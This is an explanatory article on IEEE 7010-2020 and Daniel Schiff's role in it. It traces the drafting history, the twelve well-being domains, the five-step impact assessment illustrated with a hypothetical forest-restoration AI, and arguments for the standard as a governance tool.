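# Daniel Schiff and IEEE 7010, the standard for assessing AI's effects on human well-being

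## How the standard was made and what Schiff did, 2017 to early 2020

IEEE 7010-2020 is a voluntary standard for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. Well-being here includes both how people feel and conditions such as health, work, community and environment. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional association that also publishes technical standards, released it on 1 May 2020. IEEE classes it as a "recommended practice", which means it gives advice rather than requirements. The rest of its title is *Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems on Human Well-Being*, where "autonomous and intelligent systems" is IEEE's term for AI.

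Daniel Schiff, a scholar of technology policy now at Purdue University, was secretary of the working group that wrote the standard and lead author of the article that introduced it to researchers. That article, *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020), argued that AI was reaching every sector of society while work on measuring its effects on people was still at an early stage.

### What well-being researchers measure

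*The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)*, a primer from the IEEE Global Initiative, IEEE's programme on AI ethics, separates four things that researchers measure as well-being: feelings, flourishing, life satisfaction and living conditions. To measure feelings, researchers ask people about emotions such as joy, fear and contentment. Flourishing, often called eudaimonia in the literature, covers purpose, autonomy, personal growth and good relationships. For life satisfaction, researchers often use Cantril's ladder, on which people rate their own lives on an eleven-point scale. These first three measures are subjective, since only the person concerned can supply the answer. Objective measures cover conditions an outsider can observe, such as life expectancy, graduation rates and income.

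The two kinds can conflict. Recorded crime may fall in a city whose residents feel no safer, and a government that looks at only one figure will misread the situation. The categories are not fixed either, since Schiff and colleagues group life satisfaction with feelings, while the Global Initiative separates them. The Global Initiative overstates the case when it says that 2013 guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics, settled "definitively" that happiness can be measured. Schiff and colleagues themselves call well-being an "occasionally contested" subject.

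Governments turned to these measures because they were dissatisfied with gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. A traffic jam raises GDP because cars burn more petrol, but it makes few drivers happier. IEEE's *Wellbeing Metrics Standard for Ethical Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017), the form that launched the standard, gives this example. It traces the movement for such measures to a 2007 European Commission conference called "Beyond GDP" and to the commission that the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economist Joseph Stiglitz to chair in 2008. Some governments now measure well-being routinely. Bhutan computes a Gross National Happiness index from nine equally weighted areas of life, and Britain's statistics office asks people about their happiness, their anxiety, their satisfaction with life and whether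 what they do feels worthwhile.

### How IEEE writes a standard

Volunteers write IEEE's standards. According to IEEE's *Standards Development Overview* (2023), a working group can officially begin only when the standards board approves a project authorisation request, a short form that gives the title, scope and purpose of the work. In groups where individuals rather than companies vote, anyone may join and each person has one vote. The IEEE society that sponsors the project later puts the draft to a ballot, and the draft usually goes through several rounds of outside review and voting before the board decides. The IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society sponsored the well-being project, which was numbered P7010 while in draft.

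Much of this standards process exists for hardware. At its meeting on 7 November 2019, IEEE SA, the association's standards arm, approved three hardware items listed with P7010: two additions to the Ethernet standard and a project to test the electrical behaviour of party balloons that touch power lines (IEEE SA, 2019).

IEEE documents differ in how firmly they bind those who adopt them. In IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* a standard in the strict sense contains mandatory requirements, a recommended practice presents the procedures that IEEE prefers, and a guide suggests alternatives without clearly recommending any. The difference shows in the verbs: as IEEE SA instructs its drafters, mandatory requirements generally use "shall" and recommended practices "should". IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice. An organisation that adopts it therefore takes on a set of "shoulds", and no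 law obliges it to adopt the document at all. (Schiff and colleagues rank a recommended practice above a "trial-use" document as well. In IEEE's own scheme trial use is a time limit of three years, which can apply to a document of any strength.)

### From a dinner debate to a published text

The idea of a well-being standard for AI goes back to a dinner debate at the European Parliament in Brussels on 11 April 2017. Mady Delvaux, the member who had steered the Parliament's report on civil law rules for robots, hosted it with IEEE. Fabrice Murtin, an OECD economist, spoke on well-being statistics. The gist, according to the slides from IEEE (2017), was that GDP is a good measure of economic activity but a poor measure of how people fare. Knowledge4Innovation's briefing paper, *Prioritizing Wellbeing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), asked how society might flourish if manufacturers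 built AI with well-being, the environment and income equality in mind as well as GDP. It proposed several next steps, including standards to promote the use of well-being metrics.

John C. Havens was executive director of the IEEE Global Initiative. Knowledge4Innovation's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the event's programme, also describes him as a former public relations executive, a former Broadway actor and the founder of a non-profit concerned with happiness and technology. He filed the project request twenty days after the dinner, naming himself as chair, and the board approved it on 15 June 2017. He expected about thirty active participants.

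Laura Musikanski, who later chaired the group, gives a slightly different order of events. In *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* (2020), she writes that the Brussels evening inspired a chapter on well-being in *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE's large report on AI ethics, and that the evening and the chapter together inspired the standard. But the first edition of the report came out in March 2019, almost two years after the board had approved the project. Drafts had circulated in 2016 and 2017, so the chapter may have influenced the standard, but it seems more accurate to say that the two developed side by side. The 2020 article's four authors all worked on both.

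The project was part of what IEEE calls the 7000 series. The 2020 article lists fourteen other projects in the series, on subjects that include transparency, algorithmic bias, children's data, facial recognition and "nudging" by machines. IEEE Transmitter (2017), an IEEE news outlet, said the series was meant to let organizations demonstrate that their products meet a high ethical level.

What P7010 was meant to be changed a good deal along the way. The 2017 form describes metrics and data that AI systems themselves should analyse and include in their programming so as to "proactively increase human wellbeing". It names manufacturers, service providers, programmers, engineers and technologists as the stakeholders, and leaves out the people on whom the systems act. The published text is a method for organisations, which consult the people affected, measure what happens to them and then improve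 the system. Here a stakeholder is any person or group that the system affects or might affect, user or not. The title changed too:

| Date | Step | Title at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2017 | Board approves the project | *Wellbeing Metrics Standard for Ethical Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* |
| 9 June 2019 | First draft | *Draft Standard for Well-being Metrics for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* |
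| 23 October 2019 | Second draft | Unchanged |
| 7 November 2019 | Board approves a modified project request | *Recommended Practice* in place of *Standard*, with the rest as in the published title |
| 2 January 2020 | Further draft | The same, as a "Draft Recommended Practice" |
| 5 March 2020 | Board approves the text | The same |
| 1 May 2020 | IEEE publishes | The same |

The board approved the P7010 project in 2017 and amended it on 7 November 2019. The catalogue entry for the finished standard gives the later date as the date of project approval (IEEE, 2020), but the board's list for that day places P7010 under "Modified PARs" (project authorisation requests). By then the group had produced two drafts, one of 88 pages in June and one of 105 pages in October (IEEE, 2019).

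Judging by the dates, the amendment turned the "standard" into a "recommended practice". The 2017 form gives the document type as "Standard", both 2019 drafts have "Standard" in the title, and every version from 7 November onwards is a recommended practice. The subject matter had changed before the title did, since IEEE already described the June draft as a standard for measuring the impact of AI. So the November decision probably brought the paperwork into line with what the group had written and also lowered the document's force from "shall" to "should".

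The reason for the lower category is less certain. The board's list gives no reason. Schiff and colleagues write that the status "reflects the state of the field", in which people still had to learn how AI affects well-being. This is plausible, because they could not yet point to any example of the standard in use, and it would have been odd to require steps that nobody had tried. But they had taken part in the process and were explaining it afterward, and the ballot comments that might confirm their explanation have not been published.

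The process took just under 33 months from first authorisation to board approval. Havens had hoped to submit the text for approval by October 2019, so the group ran some months late. It still finished well within the 48 months that another IEEE group, the P1076 Working Group, treats as normal in its *Operating Procedures*.

### Schiff and his co-authors

Schiff came to the project from philosophy and social policy rather than engineering. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Schiff, 2026), he took a philosophy degree at Princeton in 2012, with a thesis called *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He then took a master's in social policy at the University of Pennsylvania and worked until 2017 as a researcher at an education charity in Philadelphia. During the drafting he was a doctoral student in public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He joined Purdue in 2022 and spent 2022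 to 2023 on leave as JP Morgan Chase's first head of responsible AI.

Schiff is an associate professor of political science at Purdue University. Purdue's *Faculty promotions and tenure approved by trustees* (2026) lists his promotion as effective 17 August 2026. University web pages are still inconsistent about his rank, and Purdue's *Daniel Schiff* lists him as both an assistant and an associate professor.

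Schiff was the working group's secretary from 2018 to 2020, and sat on the policy and well-being committees of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2018 and 2019. When Marvel (2021) sought officers for two new IEEE robotics groups in *IEEE SG on HRI update*, the chair was to organise meetings and keep the project on schedule, and the secretary was to keep minutes, attendance and the successive revisions of the document. If P7010 divided the work in the same way, Schiff managed the versions of the text and was well placed to know the standard thoroughly, but this does not make him its author. The group was already at work under Havens's authorisation when Schiff became secretary, and IEEE names Musikanski as its chair. Schiff's clearest individual contribution is his writing about the standard, including two publications on which he is lead author.

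Schiff wrote the 2020 article with Aladdin Ayesh of De Montfort University in Leicester, Musikanski of the Happiness Alliance in Seattle, and Havens. All four had been members of the working group, so the article is an insider's account, though they state that its opinions are their own, not IEEE's.

### The workshop paper of May 2019

A year earlier, and five weeks before the first draft, Schiff had set out the thinking behind the project in a four-page paper for a workshop on digital well-being in Glasgow. His co-authors on that occasion were Musikanski, Havens and Zvikomborero Murahwi of Johannesburg. Schiff, Murahwi and colleagues (2019), in *A New Paradigm for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Development*, put forward six principles for measuring well-being:

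1. **A broad conception of well-being.** Scores for mood and life satisfaction are powerful even alone, but an assessment should also cover areas such as education, community, health, work and environment.
2. **Engagement with users and stakeholders.** The organisation talks to the people who use the product and to those it affects indirectly, looking past the usual questions of safety and efficiency.
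3. **Rigorous but flexible indicators.** An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands for some aspect of well-being. Organisations should draw on scientifically valid ones and interpret them with the particular product and its users in mind.
4. **Repeated data collection.** Existing data serve as a baseline, a picture of how things stood before the product arrived. Later measurements then show whether harms fell or benefits appeared.
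5. **Learning from the data.** Results should lead to changes in design and deployment, and to reports both inside and outside the organisation.
6. **Iteration.** Products and their settings change, so the measuring has to go on.

Most of this went into the standard, which divides the work into five repeating activities. The second principle is the important change from the 2017 form. Havens's request did not mention asking people what a system does to them, but in the workshop paper the organisation uses those conversations to decide what to measure.

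The fourth principle poses the hardest problem, because if users of an app report lower life satisfaction after a year, the cause may be the app or it may be a recession. Schiff and colleagues called good causal evidence "challenging but optimal", but their four-page paper had no room to explain how a company would get it. The third principle is also somewhat in tension with itself, since researchers validate a questionnaire in a particular form for particular populations, and each adjustment to suit a product moves it further from the version they tested. The paper offers one set of sample indicators, from Musikanski's own Happiness Alliance, and no results from any AI product.

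### Was it the first AI ethics standard?

Biographies of Schiff describe IEEE 7010 as a first, but they differ on how broad that claim is. Purdue University's *Daniel S. Schiff* calls it "the first AI ethics standard". His Purdue directory entry calls it "the first AI ethics industry standard, focused on the impacts of AI" on people's well-being. *Daniel S. Schiff*, on his own website, uses nearly the same words without the comma. The comma makes IEEE 7010 the first industry standard on AI ethics of any kind, whereas the version without it claims only that it was the first such standard to deal with well-being.

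The broad claim that IEEE 7010 was the first AI ethics standard is wrong. On 30 April 2016, four years before IEEE 7010, Britain's national standards body published BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), known as BS 8611, a guide to identifying and reducing the ethical harms of robots. A trade press report from the time, Process Online's *Official standard for robot ethics released*, described it as the first official standard on robot ethics. The hazards it mentioned included robots that deceive, robots that people become addicted to, and self-learning systems that exceed their remit. One could object that BS 8611 covers robots rather than AI in general, and that it is only a guide. The second objection is weak because IEEE 7010 is itself only a recommended practice.

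The first claim is false because in October 2019 Canada's CIO Strategy Council, an accredited standards body, published a national standard on the ethical design and use of automated decision systems. That standard is not specific to robots, and it sets minimum requirements. Global Government Forum's *Canadian CIO group publishes national AI standard* (2019) reported that the council also claimed a world first.

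Schiff and colleagues are more careful in the 2020 article, where they call IEEE 7010 "one of the first international standards" on the social and ethical implications of AI and, "to our knowledge", the first industry standard on AI's implications for well-being. The British and Canadian documents don't contradict these claims, because both are national and neither is about well-being. The article also supports the more modest claim that IEEE 7010 was the first standard in the 7000 series to be published.

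## How the well-being impact assessment works: the 2020 text

The main part of IEEE 7010 is the well-being impact assessment, a method for consulting people, measuring an AI system's effects and improving the system. IEEE addresses it to designers, developers, engineers, programmers "and others", and Schiff and colleagues include organisations that build, buy or evaluate AI. The assessment has five activities, with checklists throughout. Annexes contain sample indicators, use cases, examples of imaginary organisations applying parts of the standard, and advice for managers.

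### What counts as well-being

Under the standard's broad definition, people have well-being when they flourish physically, mentally and socially in a way that can last, their economic needs are met, and the natural environment around them is thriving. The definition covers communities and whole populations as well as individuals. An AI system that pleases its users but pollutes the local river therefore harms well-being, even if nobody feels any different.

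The standard divides well-being into twelve domains: affect (people's feelings), community, culture, economy, education, environment, government, health, human settlements, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. Some domains are broader than their names suggest. Environment includes pollution, waste and ecological diversity, and government includes the indicators for human rights.

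In their main description, Schiff and colleagues say there are twelve domains but list only eleven. The missing one is satisfaction with life, which appears in the recommendations at the end of their May 2020 preprint. The omission is probably a slip, but the October 2020 conference version repeats the short list and cuts the full one, so anyone who reads only that version won't see the twelfth domain. The 2019 workshop paper suggests where the number comes from. It listed ten areas of people's circumstances, from education to human settlements, and treated feelings and life satisfaction as two general measures beside them, which makes twelve in total.

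### Internal analysis and stakeholder engagement

*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) favours impact assessment as a way to turn companies' AI principles into practice, and applies the procedure to forest restoration. In its example, an imaginary company sells an AI system that picks sites for planting trees according to how much carbon they could store. Real forestry projects were already using AI to estimate carbon storage from satellite and drone images, but the indicators and the company's decisions are hypothetical. Schiff and his colleagues knew of no restoration project that had assessed its AI in this way.

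The company begins with five questions about its own product. Applied to the forest system, they go roughly as follows:

1. What is the AI system? It is a model that predicts how much carbon a piece of land would store under trees.
2. What need does it meet? Governments want to restore forests and slow climate change.
3. Who uses it, including people the company did not have in mind? Local governments buy it. A land speculator might also like to know which plots are about to become valuable.
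4. Who else might it affect? The list includes native groups who hunt and gather on the land, farmers, timber businesses, landowners and conservationists.
5. How likely are good and bad effects, and what can the company do about them? Besides storing carbon, new forest could alter species diversity, the local economy and the lives of native groups.

(The speculator is an added example. The other answers follow the paper.)

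The company then tests its guesses in interviews and focus groups with the people concerned. It asks how they use the system or expect to use it, and what benefits and harms they have experienced or foresee. This goes well beyond ordinary product testing, which mostly checks whether customers can use the product. Schiff and colleagues expect a company that makes AI for schools to talk to pupils, teachers, parents and administrators, and one that sells to the criminal justice system to talk to people who are in that system as well as the officials who run it.

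In the forest case, these conversations also have a practical purpose. A model that accounts only for carbon may select land that matters to an indigenous group or shelters an endangered species. Schiff and colleagues point out that the people who lose out may reject the planting or work against it, in which case the carbon targets fail as well. They hope that engagement will build consensus, and it may, but timber businesses and conservationists can understand each other and still want different things from the same land. Schiff and colleagues give no procedure for settling such a dispute.

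### The indicators dashboard

After listing the likely effects, the organisation chooses how to measure them. The set of indicators for one AI system is called an indicators dashboard. Schiff and colleagues use air pollution as an example. A developer sees that the environment is a concern, identifies dirtier air as the specific risk, and uses a validated measure of air pollution to find out whether it has risen.

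The standard provides sample indicators for every domain, drawn from established well-being surveys and indices. Musikanski called the collection "near encyclopedic" in her 2020 review. An organisation records the source and domain of each indicator it picks, why it chose the indicator and any changes it made.

The forest company starts with two indicators from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a set of global targets tracked by official statistics. One is the share of land covered by forest and the other is the share that is degraded. After talking to stakeholders, the company adds three more from the same source, on disease, disaster losses and public participation. In the table below, these three indicators come from the paper, while the fourth indicator, the reasons, the domains and the adaptations are illustrative.

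| Indicator | Source | Reason | Domain | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who need treatment or other help against neglected tropical diseases | UN goals, 3.3.5 | New forest may change where disease spreads | Health | Count only districts near the planting sites |
| Direct economic losses from disasters, relative to global GDP | UN goals, 1.5.2 | Forests reduce floods and landslides | Economy | Count losses in the valleys below the sites |
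| Share of cities where civil society takes a direct part in planning | UN goals, 11.3.2 | Residents may have no say over the land | Government | Count villages instead of cities |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | Cantril's ladder | The project may affect lives in ways nobody predicted | Satisfaction with life | None |

The last column matters here because one company's trees will not noticeably change disaster losses as a share of world GDP, and a statistic about cities is poorly suited to a forest. Schiff and colleagues recognise that many indicators describe nations, whereas an AI system may affect far fewer people. For this reason, the standard lets organisations adapt indicators while keeping as close as possible to the validated originals. But the adaptations in the table are large enough to lose the scientific backing that Schiff and colleagues call a "hallmark feature" of the standard.

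The three indicators from the paper are also all objective. A company that adopted only these would never ask residents how their lives were going, which is why the table includes Cantril's ladder. The paper allows indicators from outside the UN goals.

Schiff and colleagues' 2020 article on the standard illustrates the dashboard with a sample for autonomous vehicles. They suggest that an organisation draw its dashboard as a picture and build it into its engineering process. Autonomous vehicles are a good example because their effects are so widespread. In the forestry paper, Schiff and colleagues mention that self-driving cars might change traffic deaths, energy use, productivity at work, the design of cities and unemployment, among other things. Those effects fall under at least five domains (health, environment, economy, human settlements and work), so a safety engineer who tracked only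 collisions would cover just part of one domain.

### Data collection and the comparison group

Before collecting data, the organisation writes a plan for what to collect, from whom, by what method and how often. The data can come from surveys, public statistics and measurements from the product itself. The organisation then takes a baseline measurement, and measures again once people have begun to use the system or been affected by it.

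The 2019 workshop paper relied on this before-and-after comparison. The 2020 text adds a second group of people who are statistically similar to the users and stakeholders. This is an improvement because a recession or drought will usually affect both groups, so the second group shows roughly how much of a change would have happened anyway.

Suppose the forest company surveys communities near its planting sites and similar communities elsewhere, before planting and two years later. These figures for average life satisfaction are invented:

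| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected communities | 6.8 | 6.5 | −0.3 |
| Similar communities | 6.9 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Gap between them | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Life satisfaction fell by 0.3 in the affected communities, but it also fell by 0.1 where the company did nothing. The estimated effect of the project is the difference between the two changes, −0.3 − (−0.1) = −0.2. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Looking only at the change in the affected communities would have exaggerated the harm, giving −0.3. Comparing the two groups only at the end would have given the same figure, because the affected communities were slightly less satisfied to begin with. Schiff and colleagues write that organisations can look at changes against the baseline "or compared to other populations", and this calculation requires both comparisons.

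It also depends on the assumption that life satisfaction would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the project. There is good reason to doubt this in the forest case, because the company did not choose its sites at random, and badly degraded land may lie in districts that were already declining faster than their neighbours. If the affected communities would have lost 0.3 points anyway, the project had no effect. The estimate can also be too small. If farmers who lose their grazing move their animals to the comparison villages and cause trouble there, the project has harmed both groups, and comparing them understates the harm.

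Sample size is another obstacle. Suppose individual answers on the ladder have a standard deviation of two points, and the company interviews *n* different people in each group in each round. The standard error of the estimate is then 4/√*n*. For an effect of 0.2 to be twice its standard error, about the usual threshold for statistical significance, *n* must be 1,600, or 6,400 interviews in all. Interviewing the same people in each round would reduce the number needed, but many forest communities don't have 1,600 adults.

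### Changing the system and starting again

In the fourth activity, the organisation analyses the data and acts on them. The analysis measures effects, may reveal unplanned uses, and shows whether earlier attempts to reduce a harm worked.

Schiff and colleagues give the forest company two ways to respond. The first, a technical one, is to add data on disease or natural disasters to its model, either as constraints or as further targets. They describe these options in words, but symbols make the difference easy to see. Let *C* be the carbon that a set of sites would store and *D* the number of disease cases the company expects there. The original system chooses the set with the largest *C*. With a constraint, it chooses the set with the largest *C* among those where *D* stays below some limit *d*. With a further target, it chooses the set with the largest *C* − *wD*, where *w* is the amount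 of carbon the company would give up to avoid one case.

The second response is organisational. If the company finds that no formula captures species diversity well enough, it takes the model's recommendations to a board that represents the various stakeholders. The board considers whether the sites are suitable, given the wildlife and how native groups use the land. The authors call it a governance board, but they describe only a power to offer feedback. They don't say whether the company could overrule it, which is probably what matters most about the board to the native groups.

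The fifth activity is iteration. The organisation revises its dashboard, its data plan and its way of consulting people based on what it has learned, then repeats the process. It can also report its results to staff, users and other stakeholders. An assessment cannot end with the design stage, because only people's experience of the working system can show what its effects are. For a forest, the process would continue for as long as somebody manages the trees. Schiff and colleagues do not discuss one drawback of iteration, which is that an indicator added to the dashboard in the second round has no baseline from before the system arrived, unless public statistics supply one.

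### Tying a change to one AI system

Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that connecting a change in well-being to a particular AI product is hard, both in concept and in practice. They say organisations should refine the assessment rather than abandon it. In the October version, they refer to "good faith efforts" to improve the methods over time.

This is a fair reply to someone who would rather measure nothing. A company that finds a fall of 0.2 and distrusts the figure still knows more than one that didn't measure at all. The reply is less useful to a company that has to decide whether to redesign its product based on that figure, and it leaves open which methods would be good enough. Other researchers have since proposed borrowing randomised trials and similar designs from policy evaluation.

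Better methods may still be unable to measure one kind of harm. In the forestry paper, Schiff and colleagues observe that many harms, such as political polarisation through social media, come from numerous AI systems acting together over a long time. A comparison group has to consist of people whom the system has not affected. Such people are easy to find for a planting scheme in one district, but they may not exist for a recommendation algorithm with a billion users. Even if they do, each company can say with some justice that other companies' products did the damage.

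### Collecting sensitive data to protect people

A thorough assessment requires information about people's health, income, work and state of mind. The May preprint lists surveys and public statistics as possible data, along with mouse clicks, physiological readings and facial expressions. It warns that companies are getting better at inferring people's emotions from such data. A company trying to find out whether its users are happy could end up monitoring them closely.

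The authors answer that privacy-preserving methods exist and that IEEE 7010 is not itself a data protection standard, though it refers organisations to safeguards such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The October version omits the second point.

This answer seems thin, given that the assessment cannot run without data. The comparison group adds to the problem, because the organisation must also collect personal information from people who don't use its product and may get nothing in return. In a small forest community, a table of disease cases by village could identify individuals even without names. But much of the risk depends on the method. An organisation can ask people how they feel, with their consent, instead of filming their faces, and it can publish only averages.

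### Thresholds, weights and remedies

Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the standard does not specify all the actions an organisation should take in response to the results, because the right action depends on the product, its effects and the organisation's circumstances. Their account gives no threshold at which harm becomes unacceptable and no weights for trading one domain against another.

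The forest company must choose the limit *d* to use its constraint and the weight *w* to use its extra target. It also cannot tell from the dashboard whether more forest justifies a fall of 0.2 in life satisfaction. The equal weights in Bhutan's happiness index are crude, but they are public. A company could carry out all five activities in Schiff and colleagues' account, report the fall in satisfaction beside the gain in carbon, and still call the project a success.

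The case for leaving this open is that a chatbot and a forest model differ so much that any fixed set of weights would suit one of them badly. Schiff and colleagues doubt that anyone could draw up a complete list matching each harm to its remedy, and they call guidance "the most challenging issue currently". This is a good argument against universal thresholds, but a weaker one against requiring each organisation to write down its own thresholds before it collects the data, much as medical researchers register in advance what will count as success in a trial. Schiff and colleagues do not propose such a rule.

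Organisations that want more detail than the article gives can consult the standard, including its annexes. IEEE offers the full text as a free download through its GET programme, which it runs with support from industry sponsors and government.

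## Schiff's case for the assessment as a governance tool, 2020 to 2021

In the May and October 2020 versions of their article on IEEE 7010, Schiff and his co-authors argued that an organisation should judge its AI system by measuring what happens to the people it affects, and that a voluntary standard could help bring this about. Schiff and his co-authors on the forestry paper of June 2020 also tried to explain why companies fail to act on their AI principles, and they revised that paper for *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* in 2021.

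### Why measure outcomes

Much research on AI ethics at the time looked for technical fixes, such as software that detects bias in an algorithm or explains its decisions. Schiff and colleagues object that these fixes can miss the social setting where people use a system. Engineers may also follow a design process that everyone assumes is ethical and never check the results. When a problem looks technical, it also falls to the engineers, which draws attention away from their employer.

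The June paper uses police facial recognition as an example of this difficulty. Engineers can reduce racial bias in such a system by some technical measure, but Schiff and colleagues think this work can't be separated from the question of whether the police should use the system at all. A survey could show whether residents feel safer or more closely watched, which a bias test would not.

There was good evidence that AI ethics favoured problems with technical solutions. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 sets of guidelines and found that privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17. Hagendorff noted that the most common topics were those for which engineers had developed, or could develop, technical fixes. However, 15 of the 21 also mentioned a group of aims that included the common good, sustainability and well-being, at least as many as mentioned transparency.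 Well-being was therefore already a popular principle, but there were too few ways to act on it.

Measurement detects harm only after someone has suffered it, whereas a bias test can stop a faulty system before release. Schiff and colleagues accept that technical tools have an important role but doubt that such tools will ever be enough alone.

### The five benefits

Schiff and colleagues list five benefits for an organisation that takes a well-being approach:

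1. Staff in different roles become aware that well-being is relevant to their work.
2. Managers get evidence about a system's effects in place of assumptions.
3. The organisation builds the infrastructure to use that evidence, including data collection, decision procedures and clear responsibilities.
4. It can manage risks to the public, to its employees and to its own reputation and legal position.
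5. It can improve its AI systems, both by reducing harms and by finding new ways to help people.

They expect awareness, evidence, infrastructure and risk management to make the improvements possible, but cite no study for any of these claims. The claim about evidence hardly needs one, since a company that measures an effect will usually know more than one that guesses. Evidence is much less certain to improve lives, because a company can know about a harm and decide that removing it would cost too much. Risk management could even work against the public, since a company can protect its brand by keeping quiet about a harm instead of reducing it.

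### Fairness, rights, sustainability and algorithmic impact assessments

Schiff and colleagues present IEEE 7010 as a complement to existing approaches. They suggest that specialists in fairness and transparency use the well-being impact assessment to find out what harm a system does, and then choose technical tools to address it. For example, a company might learn from a survey that people rejected by its hiring software have lost confidence and stopped applying for jobs. The survey could prompt the company to use a fairness tool, which it might not otherwise have done, to check whether the software wrongly rejects one group more often than another.

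Sustainability fits the standard easily, because the standard's definition of well-being already includes a thriving natural environment. Human rights fit less well, although Schiff and colleagues call the standard consistent with a human rights perspective and point to its indicators for rights. A right is usually meant to protect a person even when others would gain from overriding it, but an indicator is an average or a total, which can improve while the authorities treat one person unjustly. Schiff and colleagues do not discuss this difference.

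IEEE 7010 most closely resembles the algorithmic impact assessment, a review of an automated system's likely or actual effects that governments often require or propose for public bodies. In May, Schiff and colleagues called the standard "highly concordant" with this approach and suggested that policymakers could use it. They mentioned recent proposals from the European Commission and a bill in the United States, the Algorithmic Accountability Act. They thought that many algorithmic impact assessments concentrated on fairness and transparency.

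In the June paper they made a sharper distinction, writing that some so-called impact assessments "fail to measure impacts at all". These assessments instead anticipate harms and recommend good practice to avoid them. This is the best reason Schiff and colleagues give for preferring a method like theirs, but the October version of the article leaves out the comparison with algorithmic impact assessments.

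### How a voluntary standard could gain force

IEEE 7010 is voluntary, so its influence depends on others giving organisations a reason to adopt it. Schiff and colleagues suggest several ways they could do so.

Public procurement is the most direct way for a government to promote a standard. A department that buys AI can write the standard into its request for proposals, and a company that wants the contract then has to follow it. Schiff and colleagues quote the United States government's 2016 research plan for AI, which raised the possibility of "specific requirements for AI standards in requests for proposals". But the plan concerned AI standards in general and came out before IEEE approved the well-being project.

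Grants could work the same way, with funders asking applicants to assess the effects of what they build. In both cases, officials would need a way to tell a good assessment from a poor one. IEEE 7010's flexibility makes this hard. An official could check that a company had interviewed stakeholders and chosen indicators, but would have no fixed list of indicators or pass mark to judge the assessment against.

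Schiff and colleagues also say that following an industry standard such as IEEE 7010 can show good faith beyond the legal minimum and reduce a company's liability. They cite no court case, and using the standard could instead increase liability. A company that measures a fall in its users' well-being and does nothing has created a written record that it knew about the problem, so its lawyers might well advise against measuring.

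Finally, companies could use IEEE 7010 to prepare for future laws. Expecting such laws was reasonable in 2020, when European and American lawmakers were already discussing assessments of algorithms, though nobody could know whether the eventual laws would cover well-being. In October, Schiff and colleagues added that the standard might itself inspire regulation.

### The recommendations and the October revision

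The May preprint ends with eight recommendations and the October version with six. The table groups them by the people they address.

| Addressed to | May 2020 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI creators, managers and investors | Use IEEE 7010; set up the staffing, tools and procedures to support it; learn what well-being is and how to measure it | Use IEEE 7010; set up the staffing, tools and procedures to support it |
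| IEEE and industry | Form a group to help people put the standard into practice | Use the recently formed group for this purpose |
| Researchers and practitioners | Adopt a shared definition of well-being that covers all twelve domains; collect, analyse and share data | Study AI's effects on well-being, ways to gather data and ways to respond to particular effects |
| Universities | Develop courses on well-being and include IEEE 7010 in AI teaching | Develop courses, centres and research programmes on well-being |
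| Governments | Regulate AI's effects on well-being; use a process like IEEE 7010 when developing or investing in AI; consider it for grants and for showing regulatory compliance | Regulate AI's effects on well-being |

The most important change is in the last row. In May, Schiff and colleagues asked governments to use the standard in specific ways and wanted international non-governmental organisations to promote model codes. By October, their request to governments was a single sentence calling for regulation, which did not name IEEE 7010. The article still discussed contracts, grants and liability elsewhere, but only to describe what might happen.

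The wording became more cautious too. The May abstract says IEEE 7010 "provides key guidance", while the October one says it "aims to provide guidance". In May, Schiff and colleagues called it "a better approach" to include both social and technical elements in standards, but in October they wrote that doing so "may be needed". They added that "far more work is needed" on how to build well-being into organisations' routines and developers' training.

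A few changes instead made the claims stronger. The October version drops "to our knowledge" from the May preprint's description of IEEE 7010 as the first industry standard on AI and well-being. It also changes "can" to "should" in the statement that fairness specialists can apply the well-being assessment before choosing their tools.

The revision also removed a promise that Schiff and colleagues had made in the preprint's introduction but not kept. They had said they would present hypothetical case studies of autonomous vehicles and healthcare robots, along with ways to fit well-being into software development. In the rest of the preprint, the vehicles appear only in a sample indicators dashboard, the healthcare robots do not appear at all, and a short passage on software engineering refers readers to the standard's annexes. The lack of case studies was a real loss, because nobody had yet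 used the standard and worked examples were the next best thing to actual use.

### Why companies don't act on their principles

By 2019 more than twenty companies had published principles or policies for responsible AI. Some were detailed, such as those of the software company SAP, which proposed a steering committee and an advisory panel on AI ethics. Others, including those of Salesforce and the Nordic firms Tieto and Futurice, mostly stated commitments. In the June paper, Schiff and colleagues use the term "principles-to-practices gap" for the difference between such statements and what companies do.

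They drew their evidence for the gap largely from other researchers' reviews and the companies' own documents. They acknowledge that a company may have described its plans elsewhere or still have been working them out. Cools (2025) later provided more direct evidence in *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, finding a gap of this kind at the BBC after interviewing 22 experts in 2023 about transparency and explainability.

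Schiff and colleagues offer five explanations, and the support for them varies a good deal:

| Explanation | The argument | Support in the June 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of AI's effects | Companies look for a few familiar problems, while many harms are social or economic and come from several systems together | Field research which found that engineers often think about single products and physical harm |
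| Many hands | Engineers feel responsible for product quality and managers for revenue, so nobody takes charge of wider effects | Mostly reasoning |
| Disciplinary divide | Engineers define ideas such as fairness too narrowly, and social scientists leave them too vague to use | Earlier scholarship and an imagined algorithm for criminal sentencing |
| Abundance of tools | People cannot tell which of the many ethics tools work | A 2019 review that identified 106 tools and methods |
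| Division of labour | The staff who build a system rarely work with those who consider its effects | Examples of separate ethics boards, with the consequences argued |

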